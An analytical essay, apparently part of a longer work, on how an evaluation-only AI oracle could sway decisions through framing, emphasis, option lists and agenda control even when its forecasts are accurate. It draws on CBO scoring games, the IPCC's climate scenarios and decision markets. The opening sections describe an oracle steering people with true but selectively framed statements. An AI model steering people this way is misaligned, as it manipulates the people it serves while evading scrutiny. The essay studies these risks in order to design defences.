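Framing, which means describing the same facts in different words, can greatly change what people choose, so an oracle might steer people with true statements alone. Experiments with hidden-aim advisers that can lie don't measure how far it could do so. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the descriptions counted lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but only 22% of another group did when the descriptions counted deaths.

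An oracle could use framing even with correct figures, by reporting that the voucher would leave 52% of adults unvaccinated and that the nurses would get 46% vaccinated. The city can prevent this by deciding in advance how forecasts are worded, as well as which outcomes they cover.

The pilots' experiment suggests that emphasis also affects what people choose. Some airports near Hamburg, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the system marked in red. The information was accurate, and many pilots said the runways were fine, but they still found the red hard to ignore. Half of the pilots who had warnings without recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one in eight who had the same table without colours. This difference could be due to chance, and nobody designed the colours to mislead, but it is a reason to keep the city's table plain.

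The order of the options may also matter. When the passenger had a heart attack, pilots tended to check only the first airport in the table. But that airport was also the closest, so either its position or its distance could explain the result. The city could avoid the problem by listing the options in a different random order for each reader.

A department could test its defences on its own staff and those of neighbouring cities. Everyone would choose between the voucher and the nurses using honest forecasts. One group would see only two outcomes on which the voucher does better, a second would see only two on which the nurses do better, and a third would see all six. If the selection changed the share choosing the voucher from 30% to 70%, about 24 people in each of the first two groups would usually be enough to detect it. The third group could then say which outcomes decided their choice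 and whether anything they cared about was missing.

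## Institutions that forecast other people's proposals

The United States Congress has had something like an evaluation-only oracle for half a century. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) forecasts how bills would affect the federal budget, and sometimes other things such as health insurance, and leaves Congress to decide whether to pass them. Its forecasters are generally competent and neutral, but the people who write the bills often strongly prefer a particular result.

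### From draft bill to estimate

Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974 so that legislators would not have to rely on the president's staff for budget figures. According to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), the agency has about 270 staff, mostly economists and policy analysts. It makes no policy recommendations because they require value judgments that aren't its to make. Brookings' *The Congressional Budget Office at middle age* attributes the office's influence in part to this refusal and to its readiness to criticise overly optimistic forecasts from presidents of its director's party.

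By law, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. An analyst reads the bill, looks at research and data on similar programmes, and talks to outside experts. The estimate shows how the bill would change spending or revenue over the next five or ten years, compared with a baseline that generally assumes current laws stay the same. For changes to the tax code, CBO has to use figures from the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, a simple estimate can be ready the same day, while a complex one can take several weeks.

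Analysts estimate the bill as written, even if its sponsors meant something else. They allow for changes in behaviour, such as more people claiming a benefit when it becomes more generous, but in a conventional estimate they hold the size of the economy fixed. Vague bills pose the same problem as the city's "weekend clinics in pharmacies". CBO (2025) lists broad legislative language first among six common sources of uncertainty.

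Budget rules require a single figure for each year, so CBO aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. Sarin (2026), in *Broken Budgeting*, gives the example of a universal preschool plan. To estimate its cost, analysts had to guess which states would join and how many parents would send their children. They arrived at $109 billion over a decade. Sarin, a law professor who once worked at the US Treasury, argues that such precise figures make lawmakers overconfident, even though the analysts say openly that the figures are uncertain.

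CBO also does some of what the evaluation-only design rules out. Every two years it publishes a list of options for reducing the deficit, drawn from many sources, with a ten-year estimate for each. One list has 76 options. The December 2016 list included ending the requirement that most Americans have health insurance or pay a penalty. CBO's *Repealing the Individual Health Insurance Mandate* gives the estimate from that list, which was that the change would reduce deficits by $416 billion and leave 16 million more people uninsured in 2026. A year later, Congress abolished the penalty in a tax law. Republicans had wanted to do so for years, so the idea hardly came from the list. But a lawmaker who needs $400 billion in savings can choose options from such a list.

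### Writing bills to fit the estimate

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has much of its influence before a bill is public. It answers thousands of informal requests a year, many from committee staff who want preliminary figures for several versions of a plan. CBO keeps these figures confidential until the proposal is public, because lawmakers want to be able to change a draft in response to them. Staff revise the plan and ask again by phone and email, much as people would with an oracle AI.

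For *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 people who draft bills for Congress. One drafter, whom Sarin quotes, said that they start with a number and "retrofit the policy to the score". Another said that with tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score".

CBO's deficit estimate for the House health-care bill improved by $343 billion in about three months in 2009. In July, CBO's preliminary estimate was that the first version would add $239 billion to the deficit, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. By the end of October, Reichard (2009) reported that the new version would reduce the deficit by $104 billion over ten years while spending $894 billion on expanding insurance. Reason attributed the change to Democrats getting better at manipulating the scoring process. A supporter could answer that they had found ways to pay for the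 plan, which is what estimates are meant to help them do. The totals alone don't show which explanation is right, because real savings and timing tricks both lower the estimated deficit.

The most common timing trick uses the ten-year limit, usually called the budget window. Suppose a tax cut costs $200 billion a year. If it is permanent, its score is $2 trillion. If the bill ends it after seven years, the score is $1.4 trillion, even if everyone in Congress expects a later vote to renew it. The opposite trick is to start a programme late, so only a few years of its costs fall inside the window. Robert Reischauer, then CBO's director, warned Congress about a version of this in 1993. The window at the time had a fixed end date in 1995, and he pointed out that pushing costs past that date would get easier as it approached.

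Many provisions of the 2017 tax law were due to expire, which helped keep its official ten-year cost to about $1.5 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, thought the true figure could be $2.2 trillion. As the expiry date approached in 2025, the cost of renewal was about to appear in a score for the first time. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against government waste, objected that senators were avoiding this by changing the baseline. If the baseline assumes that the expiring tax cuts continue, renewing them adds no cost. CBO estimated that the Senate's bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over a decade under the usual baseline. Under the senators' baseline, the same bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion.

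Together, the two steps mean that the cost of a tax cut's later years may never be counted. The forecast for the first law omits those years because the cut is temporary, and the forecast for the second because the cut already exists. No forecaster had to misreport anything for this to happen. The people who wrote the bill also influenced what its forecast would be compared with, and a city department could do the same by choosing a flattering "no campaign" figure for its table.

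Sarin mainly objects to what the scores leave out. A child who goes to preschool this year won't be paying taxes within ten years, so the estimate includes the cost of the teachers and misses most of the benefit. She argues that neutral forecasters can produce results that are biased against long-term public investment. She wants more of that investment, but that doesn't make her wrong, and people who favour tax cuts similarly object that conventional estimates hold the economy fixed. Both complaints are about which outcomes the estimates cover, and Congress largely controls that. CBO can add information about later decades to an estimate, and can model effects on the whole economy if Congress asks, but the rules and the newspapers use the ten-year deficit figure.

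### The 24 million

Sometimes debate over a bill centers on a figure other than its effect on the deficit. In March 2017, House Republicans proposed the American Health Care Act, which would have replaced much of the Affordable Care Act, the health law that President Obama signed in 2010. CBO and the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by $337 billion over a decade and leave 24 million more people uninsured in 2026 than current law would.

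The next morning, KFF Health News' round-up of newspaper coverage, *24 Million More Would Be Uninsured Under GOP Replacement Plan By 2026* (2017), used the second figure in its headline. The *New York Times* put both figures in its headline, with the uninsured first. According to *5 takeaways from the CBO's analysis of the Republican health care plan* (Kelsey, 2017), the bill's supporters had spent the previous week attacking CBO's record but found parts of the report they could welcome. ABC News reported that they were quick to stress the first figure, $337 billion.

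Republicans then revised the bill, and CBO estimated it again.

| Version | Additional uninsured in 2026 | Deficit reduction over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| First version, March 2017 | 24 million | $337 billion |
| Revised version, later in March | 24 million | $151 billion |
| Version the House passed, May | 23 million | $119 billion |

The revisions gave up nearly two-thirds of the savings and barely changed the forecast number of uninsured people, which critics were quoting. For the version the House passed, CBO forecast 51 million uninsured people under 65 in 2026, compared with 28 million under current law. The House had voted without waiting for that estimate. The bill never passed the Senate, but it had other problems there, and nobody can say how much the forecast contributed to its failure.

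The 24 million included people who would have lost a place in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, people who would have found insurance too expensive, and people who would have chosen to go without it once there was no penalty. Republicans doubted that the last group would be so large. The Washington Examiner's *CMS actuaries break with CBO* describes how they questioned in particular whether people who could get free or nearly free coverage would give it up just because the penalty had gone.

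Later estimates partly supported them. In November 2017, CBO estimated that ending the penalty alone would leave 13 million more people uninsured in 2027. HealthExec's *Individual mandate repeal won't be as bad for insurance coverage* reports that CBO later reduced this to 8.5 million. The government's health actuaries put the effect at about 4 million by 2026. The American Health Care Act would have ended the same penalty, so the 24 million probably rested partly on an assumption that CBO soon revised. The total would still have been very large, but the debate might have gone differently if the table had listed each group separately, with a range.

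### How accurate the estimates have been

In *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections* (2013), Elmendorf, the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), told a member of Congress who had asked that the office does go back to check its estimates of bills, but that checking is often impossible. Most of the bills it estimates never become law, and Congress often amends the others after the estimate. Even when a bill passes unchanged, its effect may be impossible to separate from the rest of a large existing programme, because nobody knows what the programme would have cost without the bill.

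He could give only a few clean comparisons:

| What CBO forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Net cost of Medicare's drug benefit through 2013 | $552 billion | about $358 billion |
| Spending under the 2009 stimulus law through 2012 | $519 billion | $555 billion |
| Extended unemployment benefits through 2012 | $199 billion | $208 billion |
| Sales of radio spectrum under a 1997 law | about $25 billion | about a third less |
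| Sales of radio spectrum under a 2005 law | about $25 billion | about 30% more |

The accurate forecasts are mostly of payments under existing rules, while the bad ones depend on markets. The drug benefit cost less than expected mainly because patents expired on many popular medicines and few new drugs replaced them, which had little to do with how Congress had designed the programme. A similar error would have affected forecasts for rival designs too, so it would mainly have misled anyone deciding whether the country could afford a drug benefit at all.

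CBO's forecasts for the Affordable Care Act got more scrutiny than most because the 2017 debate was partly about whether to believe the office. Tom Price, the health secretary, claimed that CBO had been wrong about that law and was wrong again. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supports the law, answered that the uninsured rate had fallen almost 90% as much as CBO predicted, after adjusting for states that refused to expand Medicaid. In its own review, CBO found that its 2010 estimate of spending on the law's main insurance subsidies was 14% too high for 2014 and 2015 combined, and 43% too high for 2016.

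CBO had also forecast in 2010 that 92% of people under 65 would have insurance in 2016. The survey figure was 90%, up from 83% three years earlier. But American Action Forum's *Comparing ACA Projections to Actual Performance* reports that since 2016 the new insurance exchanges have had over 11 million fewer customers a year than CBO first expected. Other kinds of insurance must have made up much of the difference. So CBO was nearly right about how many people would be covered but badly wrong about how they would get their coverage, which is what somebody designing the next reform would need to know. An outside study, summarised in the Commonwealth Fund's *How Did the CBO Do in Forecasting the ACA's Impact?*, judged the forecasts "reasonably accurate" overall, and I think that is fair.

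CBO has a longer record for the budget as a whole. CBO (2026) reports an average error of about 6% for revenue and 3% for spending, for forecasts made several months before the budget year starts. These figures slightly overstate how accurate its estimates of bills are, since most of next year's budget looks like this year's. A forecast can also miss because its condition fails. In January 2025, CBO forecast $76 billion in customs duties for the year, assuming tariffs would stay as they were. President Trump raised them, and the government collected $195 billion. The forecast may still have been accurate for the case in which tariffs didn't change.

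Bills that fail leave the bigger gap in CBO's published record, because their forecasts can never be compared with results. The record could not reveal any misreporting in the forecast of 24 million, for example.

### Climate scenarios that people came to treat as plans

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, takes its proposals mostly from computer models, while CBO gets them from politicians. The IPCC aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing any, but its reports contain hundreds of scenarios for keeping warming below some limit, and these can influence what governments think is possible.

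External research teams produce most of these scenarios with integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, energy and land use together. A team typically sets a temperature limit and assumes a cost for each technology, and the model searches for the cheapest way to stay within the limit. The model is therefore a planner, closer to Karnofsky's longer program than to a forecaster that predicts the results of one proposal at a time.

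In the IPCC's 2014 report, 116 scenarios were likely to keep warming below 2°C. Sabine Fuss and colleagues counted 101 that involved removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. The usual method was to grow plants, burn them for energy and bury the carbon dioxide, which hardly anyone had done on a commercial scale. Carbon removal appeared so often partly because the models discount future spending. At 5% a year, a typical rate for such models, spending $100 in 55 years counts as about $7 today. At 2% it would count as about $34. A search for the cheapest path at the higher rate will tend to put off expensive work, and carbon removal allows that delay while still meeting the temperature limit.

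The climate scientists Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argued in *Science* in 2016 that relying on carbon removal was a gamble, and that poor countries would suffer most if it failed. Silke Beck and Martin Mahony, who study how the IPCC works, argued that the panel had helped to make a speculative technology look like a normal part of climate policy by repeatedly assessing pathways full of carbon removal. Nobody had recommended the technology, but it was in nearly every option that met the target.

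The panel replies that it reviews existing research and doesn't commission the scenarios or endorse their assumptions. It states in its later reports that the scenarios don't cover all possible futures. In its 2018 report on 1.5°C, it highlighted four contrasting pathways. One relied on much lower energy use and on growing forests, and buried no carbon from burning plants. Another buried nearly 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2100. The panel warned in the same report that carbon removal at such a scale was unproven and that depending on it was a major risk.

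I find this convincing as a defence against the charge of prescribing, but less convincing about influence. A reader in 2014 who wanted to compare a future of low energy demand with one of carbon removal would have found very few examples of the first. Some modelling teams then wrote new scenarios, partly in response to the criticism, and these changed matters in a way that better forecasts for the old scenarios wouldn't have. The city could have the same problem if it takes its option list from whatever a planning program finds cheapest, even if people then choose from the list themselves.

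### Who gets to write the list

Whoever controls the list of options can get much of what they want, even when the forecasts are honest. The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal set out the basic argument in 1978, using school budgets. In their model, a school board proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. If they reject it, spending falls to a low level fixed by law.

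Suppose the typical voter would like the district to spend $10 million, the fallback is $6 million, and this voter dislikes overspending and underspending equally. The fallback is $4 million too low, so the voter will accept anything up to $14 million. A board that wants to spend as much as possible can propose $13.9 million and win. Perfect forecasts of what each budget would do for the schools wouldn't change the result, because the voter already knows which of the two is better. A worse fallback would let the board get even more. If somebody else could put $10 million on the ballot, it would easily beat the board's proposal.

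In the city, a director who wants the voucher could submit it with two weak alternatives, and the oracle would correctly forecast that the voucher does best. So an evaluation-only design gives the power to influence decisions by choosing the options to whoever writes them instead of to the machine, and that person may have no better claim to it.

Congress has partly the same problem. CBO must put committees first, especially those handling budgets, spending and taxes, and it works closely with the leaders of both chambers. Ordinary members can email a draft and ask for a preliminary estimate, but CBO provides one only if time allows. A member with a good idea and no allies on a committee may therefore have to argue for it without an estimate, even though colleagues often won't vote until they have seen one.

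This seems like one of the better arguments for an AI oracle over a human office. It could answer the backbencher as quickly as the chairman. The city could let any staff member or resident submit a proposal, and forecasting a few dozen more would take very little extra computation. Screening would become the hard part, because a list open to anyone will attract careless proposals and some dishonest ones.

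### Decision markets

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed decision markets, which take open submission much further. People bet on what will happen if an organisation adopts a proposal, and they get their money back if it doesn't. For the voucher, the city could open one market for contracts that pay according to next January's vaccination rate if it hands out vouchers, and another for contracts that pay on the same basis if it doesn't. If the first contracts trade at 48% and the second at 45%, traders expect more vaccinations with the voucher than without it.

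Under Hanson's full scheme, which he calls futarchy, voters and their representatives decide how to measure national welfare, and betting markets are used to estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise welfare. Anyone may propose a policy, but each market needs traders willing to study it, so the number of proposals has to be limited. The obvious way is to charge for entry, for instance by auctioning a limited number of slots, which would also discourage people from submitting proposals they expect to fail.

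Most of the screening then happens in the market, where traders who spot a bad proposal can profit by betting against it. A price replaces the department's judgement about what belongs on the list. Proposals therefore don't need a human author, and a program could submit them as long as it could pay. Futarchy separates generating options from judging them, but it doesn't limit who can generate them.

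Until recently there was little evidence about how this works with real decisions. Cryptocurrency organisations have started to supply some, since they already have tokens to trade and face few regulations about how they govern themselves. Optimism, which runs a network for cheaper transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, held a trial between March and June 2025 to award five grants of 100,000 of its own tokens each. Traders forecast how much a grant would increase the value of the assets that users had deposited with each of about twenty candidate projects. The five projects with the highest forecasts got the grants. The traders bet with play money, which limited what they could lose by being careless.

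The market forecast that the five winners would add roughly $240 million in deposits between them, but they added roughly $30 million. The optimizer's curse would explain some overestimation in the top five of twenty, but much less than eightfold. Deposits also rise and fall with cryptocurrency prices, which no grant could control. The market was better at ranking the projects than at forecasting the size of their gains. Its picks did somewhat better than those of Optimism's usual grants committee, but a single project accounted for most of the difference, so this may have been luck.

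There were about four applicants for every grant, but it is harder to say whether good proposals were scarce. Every option gave 100,000 tokens to a named project, so the traders were choosing among recipients. Nobody could propose a smaller grant, a grant in instalments, or a plan to spend all 500,000 tokens on something else. An open market for proposals would have tested whether outsiders could come up with better ideas than the organisers. This trial barely tested that part of Hanson's scheme, so its results are better evidence of how well traders forecast than of how well people write proposals.

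### How far these bodies resemble an oracle

The most obvious difference is speed. An office of 270 people that sometimes needs weeks for one bill limits how often anyone can revise a draft and ask again. Even under that limit, the score of the 2009 House bill improved by $343 billion. With an oracle that answered in seconds, drafters could try thousands of variants of an expiry date or an eligibility rule in an afternoon, and the finished bill would fit the budget window much more closely. A city with an oracle would probably need to limit the number of questions, which Congress has never had to do.

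CBO is also staffed by people, which protects its users in ways they seldom have to think about. It hires without regard to party, bans financial conflicts of interest, and has staff at several levels review each product. Someone who noticed a colleague skewing the figures could complain or talk to a reporter. If one analyst has a blind spot about nurses' hours, another may not. An oracle's estimates all come from the same system, so if forty cities use it, they all get the same blind spot. However, a city could ask an oracle the same question a hundred times with the sponsor's name changed to see whether the answer changed, a test that wouldn't work on an analyst who remembers the first bill.

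When CBO publishes a forecast, the president's budget staff, the health actuaries and a number of think tanks may publish their own. CBO compares its forecasts with theirs and posts some of its data and computer code for others to check. In the dispute over the insurance penalty, the actuaries' much lower figure gave Congress a reason to doubt CBO's figure of 13 million, which CBO was already reconsidering. A city whose only forecaster is an AI system from one supplier would have no other forecast to compare unless it paid for a second forecaster.

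Rival forecasters help only when they make different mistakes. In 2010, three other organisations also forecast the cost of the Affordable Care Act's subsidies. CBO came much closer than they did for 2014 and 2015. For 2016, its forecast was about the same as the average of theirs, but both were much too high, so their agreement was poor evidence of accuracy. All four organisations worked from the same surveys and lacked experience with a law of this kind. Two AI oracles trained on much the same text could easily agree for the same reason.
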